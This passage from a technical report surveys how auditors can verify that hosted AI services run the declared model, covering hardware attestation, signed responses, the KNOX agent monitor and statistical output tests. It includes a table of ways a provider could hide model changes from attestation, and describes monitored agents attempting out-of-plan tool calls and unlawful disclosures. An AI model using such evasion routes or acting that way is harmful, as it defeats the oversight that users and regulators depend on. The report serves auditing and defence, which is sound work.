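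The verifier needs proof that the CPU and GPU reports come from the same launch. Otherwise the provider could pair a CPU report from one machine with a GPU report from another. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes one solution, a specification from the company OPAQUE. The server requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, a service that holds the decryption key for the model's weights. The CPU and GPU evidence then ties that challenge, the measurement of the running program and a new encryption key to one launch. If any part fails to match, the broker withholds the decryption key and the server can't decrypt the model.

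Withholding the key strongly protects a developer whose model runs on someone else's machines, because the host can't run the weights outside an approved environment. It gives an auditor less assurance about the developer, because the developer has its own unencrypted copy. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. Its public suite of 91 tests uses synthetic certificates and skips the GPU's signature check, so passing the tests confirms the code's logic but provides no evidence about a particular machine.

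### Why each response needs a signature

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. That is enough for a customer sending secrets to one known machine, but an auditor of a public service faces many machines and a router that chooses among them. The provider could keep one correctly configured server for inspections and answer customers from others. It could also send requests to the wrong servers by mistake, as Anthropic did with some requests in August 2025 because of a routing fault.

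Signing each response solves this problem. The environment produces a signature

σ = Sign(H(request) ‖ H(response) ‖ H(weights) ‖ time)

with its private key, and the customer checks σ against the public key in the attestation report. If a smaller model answered, the customer would receive either a signature that names different weights or no valid signature at all. The check is cheap, because the chip has to sign a report only once to vouch for the key. In *KNOX*, a prototype described below, the hardware report took about 4 milliseconds and a signature with the internal key about 0.1.

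Each signature covers only the response it accompanies, so an auditor who receives 1,000 properly signed answers learns nothing about the answers other customers received. To cover those answers too, either customers' software must check signatures automatically and raise an alarm when one is missing, or customers must keep their signed responses for the auditor to sample.

### What the protection costs

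Encryption slows the movement of data in and out of the GPU but barely affects the calculations inside it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran Llama-3-8B on one H100 with and without protection. For a single request, protection reduced speed from 117 to 99 tokens a second, or 15%. With 64 requests at once, speed fell from 971 to 943 tokens a second, under 3%, and the wait for the first token rose by 16%. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for one with 70 billion, since a larger model spends more of its time calculating.

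Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, tested models of up to 397 billion parameters on a machine with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. Confidential mode increased the time needed to send the GPU one piece of work from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a synthetic test that sent about 181 pieces of work for each step of text generation, this made a step 2.4 times as long. Bundling all the work into one package reduced the increase to 4%. Ordinary serving software therefore lost 30–40% of its performance in bad configurations, while a well-configured service lost 1–3%. MiniMax-M2.7, with 229 billion parameters, lost about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight.

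Speed is therefore a weak reason for a provider to refuse attestation, at least on a single machine. Asad and Grunseid did not measure startup and attestation time, and they left out models spread over several machines, where they expect the problem to be harder. NVIDIA supports confidential computing across up to eight GPUs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper on a rival cryptographic method, objects that the approach ties a service to particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A company that serves one model on several kinds of chip could attest only part of its traffic.

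### Attestable Audits: tying a score to a response

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, designed a protocol that connects a safety test to the answers users later receive. It keeps the model secret from the auditor and the test questions secret from the provider, who might otherwise train on them. The protocol has three stages:

- In the optional preparation stage, the provider sends the encrypted model into an enclave, which compresses it and publishes an attestation that links the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
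- In the audit stage, the provider sends in the model and the auditor sends in the test code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, outputs one overall score and signs a record that ties the score to the hashes of the model, code and questions. The record goes into a public log.
- When users arrive, a new enclave fetches the record, loads the model and aborts if the hash differs. Each user receives an answer with an attestation that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

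For Harbour, a school could check that the model answering its pupils is the one that scored 98% on the forged-prescription test. If the school later found that the model helped with forgeries, it could give a regulator the signed answer as proof of a weakness in the test.

The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. It was tested on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summaries and toxic requests. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, so a 300-token answer would take almost three minutes. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $2.61 on an unprotected CPU and $0.12 on a GPU. These prices imply that the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that is the figure for the unprotected CPU. Most of the gap comes from using CPUs, and the later GPU measurements suggest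 that a modern version would lose far less.

The model scored 51.4% on general knowledge inside the enclave and 52.6% outside it on the same number of processor cores, so the enclave did little to lower the score. The full-precision model on the GPU scored 58.9%, though it also had a longer context. This gap is a problem for the preparation stage, where the attestation proves that the small model was made from the large one and the paper treats the small model's audit as a valid approximation for the large one. The two can behave differently, so a user of the large model should not assume the small model's score applies to it.

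### The grant-evaluation design and KNOX

Bicakci's system for scoring grant applications applies the same idea to individual decisions. When the agency adopts its scoring policy, it signs a reference manifest and places the manifest in a public log. The chip measures the model, the rubric and the prompt template. A verifier independent of the agency compares these measurements with the manifest, and a key created for the session signs the record of each evaluation.

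The chip does not measure the software that cleans each application, because that software runs before the file enters the protected environment. An auditor has to repeat the cleaning on the original file and compare the hashes. Bicakci's design, published without a prototype or measurements, assumes models with tens of billions of parameters. Bicakci says an agency should measure the overheads in its own system.

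*KNOX* is a working system. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, address the European Union's AI Act, which requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes where authorities can observe AI systems before release. Their system monitors AI agents, models that take actions such as sending email. A planning model reads the user's request and lists the steps it should require. A monitor inside the protected environment then compares every action with that list and blocks any that don't match. It records each decision in a chain of hashes,

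cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ seqᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the hash of record i and seqᵢ its position. Deleting or reordering a record changes the final value, which the chip signs once for the whole run. Several regulators can check the same file separately, without seeing the weights.

The team used an Intel TDX machine with an H100. A 9-billion-parameter model did the planning, and three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters carried out the tasks, using simulated tools that returned placeholder results. The monitor blocked every attempt to use a tool outside the plan. The added work took less than 1% of the running time, excluding the overhead of the protected environment itself.

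The chip's launch report covers the operating system's core and starting files, but not directly the restrictions that *KNOX* creates for each request. A regulator can see which restrictions the system was supposed to apply, but has no hardware proof that it installed them. Duddu and colleagues suggest adding the restrictions to the chip's runtime measurements, but leave this to future work. They also exclude attacks that require physical access to the machine.

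### Services that publish attestations

Several smaller companies already sell attested access to open-weight models, mainly as a privacy feature. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice. The model runs in a protected machine, the chip signs a report of the code, and an auditor compares that report with fingerprints of the public source code. Public logs keep the reports and code changes, so an auditor can later check what ran on a particular day.

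Some of these services, according to their sellers, provide a signature or proof for each answer. 0G (2026) states in a press release that its live network, which combines Intel TDX with NVIDIA H100 or H200 GPUs, signs every response with a key created inside the protected environment. OLLM (2025), a gateway company, announced that its customers could use Phala's protected versions of Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, DeepSeek and GPT-oss and look up a proof for each request. In September 2026, the developer Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, which gives each business customer its own installation. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can inspect it.

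Published evidence may still be poorly examined. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software underlying these services, a 2025 review of a component called dstack. Volunteers do most of the checking. One company, teemoon, has reviewed every software image that NEAR AI has released since July 2026, dozens in all. It recorded an unprotected control interface in August but missed the two further weaknesses that an attacker combined with it in November. Four volunteer reviews of Venice, including one by Miller, missed a flaw that could have let someone in control of the company's servers read customers' answers.

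### What frontier laboratories offer

The largest developers are only beginning to use hardware attestation. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI announced Private Inference, a pilot for a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts stay encrypted while OpenAI's models process them in what the company calls "attested confidential environments", whose security outsiders can verify. The Chinese news report *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (IT之家) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how the system works, who is testing it or when it will launch, so an auditor can't yet tell whether the attestation would cover the weights and system prompt or only the privacy protections.

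Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference but has not released a service that attests its models to customers. Its paper *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) acknowledges that users today cannot check whether an answer came from the model the developer names. The paper reports research on mathematical proofs of correct computation, which is a different technique from attestation. Anthropic signs the reasoning text that some Claude models return, but only so that its own servers can recognise the text when a customer sends it back, and outsiders can't use the signature to identify the model.

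*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty methods of governing AI at inference time as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D or speculative. It rates running a model in an attested environment as near-term, meaning roughly two to three years of integration work. Ansari attributes the delay to the companies' decisions, since the technology exists. The paper rates issuing a hardware-backed certificate for every output as requiring R&D, meaning roughly five to ten years.

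The ratings are based on academic papers and on documentation, as of 22 May 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and, in less detail, Amazon Bedrock. Google offered protected virtual machines, but not for its Gemini service, and none of the four providers certified individual outputs. A second rater independently scored seven of the twenty methods and agreed exactly on five. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, was 0.74 with near misses counted as partial agreement and 0.53 without.

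The evidence predates OpenAI's pilot. Ansari also left out Azure OpenAI, considering it largely a repackaging of OpenAI's service, so the ratings omit Microsoft's confidential inference service, which has a published list of approved versions. They also omit specialist hosts such as 0G, which claims to sign every response already. The estimate of five to ten years looks too pessimistic for open-weight models of moderate size, but is more plausible for the largest closed models, which may run across many machines and several kinds of chip.

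### What lies outside the measured boundary

An attestation covers only the components that the chip measured and anything that those components measured in turn. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* excludes flaws in the application itself and the security of networks and storage outside the protected environment. A hosted assistant depends on several parts that the attestation does not cover: a router that runs before the request reaches the model, a misuse filter that may run on another server, and a search index that may change every hour.

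The incidents of November 2026 show how much the boundary matters. OpenRouter disconnected Phala, apparently after a security researcher's test showed that somebody was misusing secrets in prompts. Miller reports that the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and that the attack also went through a monitoring system outside the protected environment. At NEAR AI, an attacker exploited flaws in the approved software and ran malicious code inside the environment between 6 and 8 November. The launch measurement would still have matched, because the chip measured the software before the attack and the flawed version was on the approved list.

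All six example changes are detectable in principle, provided that the boundary is wide enough and somebody compares the result with the manifest.

| Change | What the attestation has to cover | How the provider could still hide it |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | The weights as the server uses them, and the code that could convert them | Hash the original file, then compress it in unmeasured code |
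| Edited hidden prompt | The complete text the model reads, hashed for each request | Add instructions on a server outside the environment |
| Steering vector | The serving code and every file it reads after launch | Load the vector later through an unmeasured control interface |
| Brand bonus | The score adjustments in the code, and the request as the customer sent it | Attach a token bias to the request at an outside gateway |
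| Looser misuse filter | The classifier and its threshold | Run the filter on a separate, unattested server |
| Smaller model for some users | The weights' hash in the signature on each response | Attest one server and send customers to another |

If a service lets callers adjust token scores, a gateway between the customer and the protected environment could add the brand bonus to the customer's request. The environment would apply the bonus and correctly sign the result. The customer would notice only if the signature covered a hash of the whole request, including its settings, and the customer's software compared that hash with one computed from the request it had sent.

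If a service measures its serving code and weights at launch but not its prompts, filters or routing, attestation would reveal only compressed weights, a steering vector in the measured files, and a bonus written into the code. It would have missed most of the changes on record from 2025, since xAI's incidents involved the prompt and Anthropic's longest fault was in the routing. If the chip reports a single value M for everything, an auditor can tell a new prompt from a new filter only if the provider also publishes the separate hashes behind M.

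### Trust in the chip maker and custody of the machines

With attestation, the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. According to *FlashProve-Next*, this means trusting the manufacturer's signing keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which result to believe. This makes it harder to pass off a false result, but it also puts the secret weights and test questions on every system, and breaking one system is enough to leak them.

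Published physical attacks on confidential-computing chips have undermined attestation keys, and Help Net Security reports that a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in the chip or an attacker has extracted it. This matters most when the audited provider owns the machines, because it then has the physical access the attacks require. Its attestation is still good evidence against careless deployment, a dishonest reseller without access to the hardware, or an intruder on the network. Against a determined provider with its own data centre, the value of attestation depends on the controls on physical access to the servers. An auditor should find out who holds the machines, whether an independent party controls access, and whether the manufacturer has revoked any compromised keys. Ansari rates none of the twenty methods adequate against a state-level operator.

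### When the approved configuration is a bad one

An attestation shows that the running system matches the manifest, but the manifest can declare a harmful configuration. If Harbour's provider lists a brand bonus under its score policy, hashes the rule and runs it as declared, every check will pass. Bicakci makes the same point about grants, where a model that consistently follows a flawed rubric will produce poor evaluations even though they are perfectly attested.

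*KNOX*, for example, uses a second language model to judge whether an agent's disclosure of personal data complies with privacy law. When Gemma-3-12B ran the agent, the system blocked 81.8% of the unlawful disclosures the agent attempted. It let the others through and recorded them in the signed chain as permitted. A regulator can check that the approved judge made those decisions but has to test the judge separately to learn how often it is wrong.

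The value of a successful attestation therefore depends on who writes and keeps the manifest. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest when the agency that runs the system also maintains the manifest, and recommends that a regulator, a standards body or a group of independent organisations hold it instead.

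## Testing outputs against a declared reference distribution

Most providers do not yet offer attestation to outsiders, and an attestation covers only what runs inside the measured boundary. An auditor who can only send requests and read answers needs another method. The provider declares in advance a reference distribution, which gives either the probabilities of the approved configuration's outputs for certain prompts or a stored sample of those outputs. The auditor then checks whether the live service still responds to the prompts in the same way.

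### What the provider declares

Suppose that Harbour gives shopping advice, and its provider wants to show that nobody has added a brand bonus. A usable reference fixes four things:

- The prompts, word for word. "Which running shoes should I buy?" and "What are good running shoes?" may draw different brands.
- The decoding settings: the temperature, the maximum length of an answer and any rule that discards unlikely tokens before sampling. One common rule, top-p, keeps only the likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to p.
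- The expected outputs. These can be probabilities, such as "Brand A comes first in 50% of answers", or a file of, say, 10,000 stored answers.
- The tolerance, meaning how far the served outputs may stray before the difference counts.

The tolerance is the hardest to set, because rounding noise varies between chips and batches. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running every hardware and software setup the auditor would accept, pooling the results, and flagging only services that fall outside the pooled range. But a broad pool hides small changes. When the team accepted two kinds of NVIDIA chip for the model Qwen3-30B, a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 became hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. If the provider chooses the pool, the auditor should ask which setups it includes and why.

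### Chance, false alarms and sample size

Most services sample their answers at random, so the auditor has to decide whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. In a hypothesis test, the null hypothesis is that the served configuration behaves like the declared one. The auditor computes a statistic, a number that grows with the difference between the two. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below a significance level chosen beforehand, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

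The significance level is the false positive rate. At 5%, one in twenty tests of an unchanged service will raise an alarm. Power is the probability that the test detects a real change of a given size.

Take a declared rate of 50% for naming Brand A first, and suppose that the served rate has risen to 55%. In a sample of 100 answers, chance alone moves the observed share by about 5 percentage points either way, so a result of 55 tells the auditor nothing. For 5% significance and 80% power, the number of answers needed is

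n = [1.96 √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780

Chance alone produces a deviation of more than 1.96 standard errors 5% of the time, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power. If nobody has declared a rate, the auditor has to sample the approved configuration too. Because both samples vary, the test then needs about 1,560 answers from each configuration, or 3,120 in all. With a stored sample of 10,000 answers from the approved configuration, the auditor needs about 850 new answers, nearly as few as with a declared rate. Halving the difference the test must detect roughly quadruples these numbers.

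Repeated testing produces more false alarms. An auditor who tests an unchanged service every hour at 1% significance runs 8,760 tests a year and gets about 88 false alarms. To reduce that to about one a year, the auditor would have to use a significance level of about 0.01%, and the brand test would then need about 2,200 answers every hour.

Researchers often compare detection methods by ROC AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true alarm rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen changed system than to a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. A method with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds that hourly monitoring requires.

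### Comparing whole answers

Counting brand names reveals only a change in brand names. A general test has to compare entire answers, and there are so many possible answers that two samples may not share a single one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, solved this with a simple measure of similarity. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which they have the same token:

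k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is the average similarity among the reference answers, plus the average among the served answers, minus twice the average between the two groups. If answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average within each group but at only 9 between groups, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. It would be close to zero if both groups came from the same configuration. To find out whether 6 is large, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and see how often the shuffled groups give 6 or more.

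The team tried this on five Mistral and Llama models, asking each to continue 25 Wikipedia fragments for up to 50 tokens. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against versions with compressed weights or a watermark, but it was weak at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It caught fine-tuning (further training on new examples) more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Training on one subject evidently shifts a model's answers on others, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the subject of the training.

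In the summer of 2024 the team tested 31 endpoints (points of access to a model) through which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. Many providers routinely run 16-bit weights, so the test flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version. It flagged 11. Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity had the most failures, and Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

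By the same measure, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A greater distance does not necessarily mean lower quality. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between distance and the difference in accuracy on a set of programming problems (R² = 0.39). The test also did not show what any company had done. Together.ai was one of only two companies that had disclosed a change likely to affect outputs, and it passed all the tests despite using compressed weights. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

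### Ranking answers against a local copy

Gao's test sends each prompt about ten times, which is unusual for a real customer. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the service once and sample repeatedly from a copy of the model that the auditor runs. They draw 100 prompts from a collection of real ChatGPT conversations and generate 100 answers to each locally.

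The local copy then scores all the answers. At every position, it lists the possible next tokens from most to least likely and records the rank of the token the answer contains. An answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer made of likely tokens scores low. The auditor finds where the service's answer falls among the 100 local scores, as a fraction r between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random. If both sides run the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. If the service uses a compressed model that picks unlikely tokens more often, the values of r cluster towards 1.

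The Cramér–von Mises test measures the bunching. It sorts the n values of r and compares them with evenly spaced ones:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Zhu and colleagues studied how well the test detects a provider that swaps the model for only part of its traffic. They raised the share of swapped answers from 0 to 100%, measured the power at each level and reported the area under that curve. This "power AUC" isn't comparable to a ROC AUC. A test whose power never exceeds its 5% false positive rate scores about 0.05. The table compares their test with Gao's, with each limited to 100 requests.

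| Change | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit Llama 3B | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| 4-bit Mistral 7B | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| 4-bit Gemma 9B | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| 8-bit versions of the same models | 0.049 to 0.132 | 0.043 to 0.158 |
| Hidden prompt that removes the model's restraints | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

Both tests are good at detecting a hidden prompt of that kind, but a provider that declares 16-bit weights and serves 8-bit ones would usually pass both. That may not matter much if the answers are almost the same.

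The team also tested live services and found that Llama 3B as served by Nebius and Novita differed from the local copy in over 95% of trials. When the researchers only changed the type of graphics chip running their own copy, the rank-based test flagged a difference in 6 to 9% of trials, slightly above the intended false-alarm rate of 5%. Gao's test flagged Mistral on Hugging Face's service every time, until Zhu and colleagues noticed that the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space cut the rate to 21%. An auditor should therefore read some of the answers before accusing a provider, because a formatting difference like this can trigger the test.

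The auditor needs access to a copy of the declared model that shows the rank of every token. Anyone can set one up for an open-weight model. For a closed model, the provider would have to grant that access or score the answers itself. If the provider does the scoring, the auditor has to trust its scores.

### Tracking logprobs

When a service returns logprobs, an auditor can do with far less text. In the method that Chauvin and colleagues call logprob tracking, the auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records the logprobs of the likeliest tokens. After N requests to the service and N to the reference, the auditor averages each token's logprob on both sides. The statistic is the mean gap between the averages:

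S = (1/m) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where m is the number of different tokens observed. If three tokens' averages have moved by 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, S is 0.10. When a token is missing from one reply's list, the method assigns it the lowest logprob on that list. Shuffling the replies between the two sides gives the p-value, as in Gao's test.

To measure sensitivity, the team built TinyChange, a benchmark of small changes to open-weight models, with 58 altered versions of each model. Some versions had 1 to 512 steps of extra training, with one example per step. Others had between a thousandth and all of their weights removed, or had random noise added to their weights. Five models of up to 8 billion parameters gave 290 altered versions. The researchers mixed the test requests with simulated traffic so that the logprobs fluctuated as they do on a busy server.

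| Method | ROC AUC | Cost per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices, with $0.14 covering one request an hour. Each benchmark test compared two sets of ten replies, so an auditor sampling at that rate would need ten hours after a change to collect a new set.

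Logprob tracking reliably detected the removal of a thousandth of a model's weights. The algebra questions did so only when about a sixteenth of the weights were removed, and Gao's test only at about half. All three had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights and here changed them far less than ordinary training did. TinyChange does not include compressed weights, hidden prompts or steering vectors, so the figure of 0.915 shows how well the method detects small changes to weights and doesn't carry over directly to the other changes a provider might make.

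The method also requires providers to accept requests for very short outputs. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. At the same prices, this minimum would raise the yearly cost from $0.14 to about $1.70, which is still cheap. The larger obstacle is that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter return logprobs, and those return between 5 and 20 per token.

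### Near-ties as a substitute for logprobs

The other 77% of endpoints return only text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from text alone by searching for "border inputs", prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. At temperature 0 a service normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input rounding noise breaks the tie, so the first token varies between requests. The same thing happened in the Thinking Machines experiment when Qwen3-235B gave different answers about Feynman's birthplace.

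Under the softmax formula, a tie between two tokens is very sensitive to weight changes at low temperature. If a change puts one of the tied tokens ahead by a logit difference of δ, its probability at temperature T becomes 1/(1 + e^(−δ/T)). For δ = 0.01, the probability rises from 50% to 50.25% at temperature 1, too small a change to detect with a practical number of samples. At temperature 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%. If one token already leads clearly, lowering the temperature makes a weight change harder to detect, because the service returns that token both before and after.

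The auditor finds border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one answer. The reference consists of 50 answers to each of five such prompts. For a check, the auditor sends each prompt three more times and computes the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's share in the reference and in the new sample. A change from a 50/50 split to 100/0 gives a distance of 0.5. Three answers to a prompt that is still evenly split will all agree a quarter of the time, so relying on one prompt would cause frequent false alarms. This would happen by chance on all five prompts in about one check in a thousand.

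The researchers tested the method on an enlarged TinyChange with nine models. It reached a ROC AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 per endpoint a year for hourly checks. Gao's test, run at temperature 0, reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 to reach 0.88. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The method failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints because they serve models that reason before answering and Bedrock hides the reasoning, so the auditor never sees the model's first token.

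### What monitoring of live services found

Chauvin and colleagues ran both methods on commercial services. For logprob tracking, they sent "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months of 2025 and collected over 1.7 million replies. They compared each run of 24 readings with the 24 before it. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

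They counted 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks AI had the highest rate, at 2.2 a year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the weights are published and fixed.

Nobody knows how many of the 37 flagged changes were real, or how many others the strict threshold missed. When the team asked providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A six-hour fault would have filled only a quarter of one 24-hour window, so the test could have missed it. On one provider, Chutes, the reported tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers think this was a superficial change in the tokenizer,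 which illustrates that a statistical alarm does not indicate how much a change matters.

The tests raised no alarms at OpenAI, but the fingerprints that Ristea and Mavroudis collected in 2026 changed constantly. The two studies cover different periods, and the alarm threshold was high, but together the results are consistent with the idea that most new fingerprints reflect infrastructure changes that barely affect the answers.

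The only outside confirmation was of a change detected by the border-input monitor. Chauvin and colleagues used the monitor to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One coincided with a 29 January entry in Together AI's public changelog, when the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B. Two more, on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, involved a version of DeepSeek-V3 that Together had also redirected to a successor that month, so those companies may have made the same switch. An auditor can use a public changelog like Together's to check both the provider and the monitor.

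### Moonshot's checks of Kimi K2 vendors

These studies used references that outsiders built. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, has declared its own reference behaviour for others to match. It publishes the model's weights, and many other companies, which it calls vendors, sell access to the model. The company states in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that K2's performance was inconsistent across vendors and that users had no easy way to check.

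The verifier sends prompts that offer the model external tools, such as a search function, and records whether the model calls a tool and whether the call follows the required format. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that on 4,000 requests to Moonshot's own service, the standard version made 1,286 tool calls and the Turbo version made 1,301, all in the correct format. When the post's author first ran the published weights on vLLM, the results were so much worse that the post describes them as "broken". The developer's own weights can therefore fail the check if the serving software handles them badly, so a low score doesn't prove that a vendor deliberately degraded the model.

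EvalScope, a testing tool that includes a version of the check, scores a vendor by how often it and Moonshot call a tool on the same prompts:

F1 = 2B / (V + R)

Here V is the number of prompts on which the vendor called a tool, R the number on which Moonshot did, and B the number on which both did. If the vendor called a tool on 700 prompts, Moonshot on 640 and both on 500, the score is 0.75.

A score below 1 doesn't prove a fault. Moonshot prescribes a temperature of 1 for the Thinking version of K2, so the decision to call a tool is partly random, and two runs of Moonshot's own service would probably differ on some prompts. The natural baseline for a vendor is the score the auditor gets by comparing two such runs. Gao's test includes such a baseline by shuffling the answers.

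Moonshot released a broader set of checks with a later model, K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported odd benchmark scores since K2 Thinking came out, and that the company traced many of these to wrong decoding settings. Moonshot now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 on its own service when the model is in thinking mode. Vendors must pass a test of such limits before the other checks begin. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes a version of this test that sends forbidden settings to the vendor and checks that the vendor rejects them.

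Wrong settings did not explain all the differences. Moonshot found a large gap between its own service and a third party's on one benchmark, then found that such gaps were widespread. It therefore published target scores and the settings that produced them: 91.0 on a test of reading text in images, 98.4 on competition mathematics and 78.8 on questions about pictures. The mathematics test requires very long answers, which expose compression and memory faults that don't show up in short ones. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each, so a vendor might run it at each release but probably not every hour.

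Vendors get test models before release, and Moonshot promises a public leaderboard of their results. This is close to what an auditor would want from every developer of open-weight models, but it has two weaknesses. First, Moonshot sells access to Kimi itself, so it is grading its competitors, and its announcement of the K2 Thinking check promotes the official service as better at calling tools. Second, Moonshot's own service is the reference, so if Moonshot changed that service by mistake, a vendor that ran the published weights correctly would appear to be at fault.

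### How the six example changes fare

No single test suits all six changes, because a test can only notice a change that affects the prompts it sends.

| Change | Test with the best chance | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | Whole answers or ranks, on ordinary prompts | Low power when only part of the traffic changes |
| Edited hidden prompt | Ranks, on ordinary prompts | Zhu and colleagues tested drastic prompts, not small edits |
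| Steering vector | Logprobs or near-ties | None of the four studies tested one |
| Brand bonus | Share of answers naming each brand, on shopping prompts | General prompts barely react |
| Looser misuse filter | Share of blocked requests, on borderline prompts | Ordinary prompts never come near the threshold |
| Smaller model for some users | Whole answers or ranks, from many accounts | The auditor's requests may never reach the smaller model |

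Whether a test detects the brand bonus depends heavily on the choice of prompts. After the letter "x", the tokens that spell a shoe brand may have a total probability of one in a million. A bonus of 1 on their logits would lower the logprob of every other token by about 0.000002, which is far less than the normal fluctuation, so even the most sensitive monitor described here would not detect it. When asked about running shoes, the same model would name the brand in 40% of its answers instead of 20%, and about 36 answers would be enough to detect the change.

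The misuse filter is similar. If Harbour's provider raises the blocking score from 0.80 to 0.90, the change affects only requests that score between those values, which the old filter blocks and the new one allows. A few dozen such requests would be enough to detect the change, but the auditor needs the filter's scores to pick them out reliably, and only the provider has those scores.

The smaller model is harder to detect when the router sends it only some of the requests. Suppose it names Brand A first in 80% of answers and the declared model does so in 50%. If the router sent every request to the smaller model, 20 answers would be enough to detect it. If it sent a random 5% there, the overall rate would be 51.5% and the test would need about 8,700 answers. If the router instead chooses by region or subscription, more answers won't help an auditor whose account is in the wrong group, so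 the test has to run from accounts like those of the affected users.

When a system prompt changes with every request, for example because it includes the date and location, the text the model reads differs from the text used to produce the reference even if nobody has edited anything. The provider can either declare a fixed date and location for test requests or include a range of dates and locations in the pool that sets the tolerance.

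### Who makes, holds and renews the reference

For an open-weight model, the auditor can download the signed weights and build the reference alone, which is the best arrangement. Only the provider can run a closed model. If the provider builds the reference unobserved, it could use a better configuration than the one it serves, or one that already contains the brand bonus. It is safer if the auditor supplies the prompts and the provider runs them on the audited configuration, either in the auditor's presence or in an attested environment like the one Schnabl and colleagues designed.

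Once the reference exists, neither the provider nor the auditor should be able to change it undetected. They can add a long random number to the file, then both sign its hash and put the hash in a public log. The auditor keeps the file. If several auditors examine the same service, it would be better for a regulator or standards body to hold the file, so that the auditors can all test against one reference and compare results.

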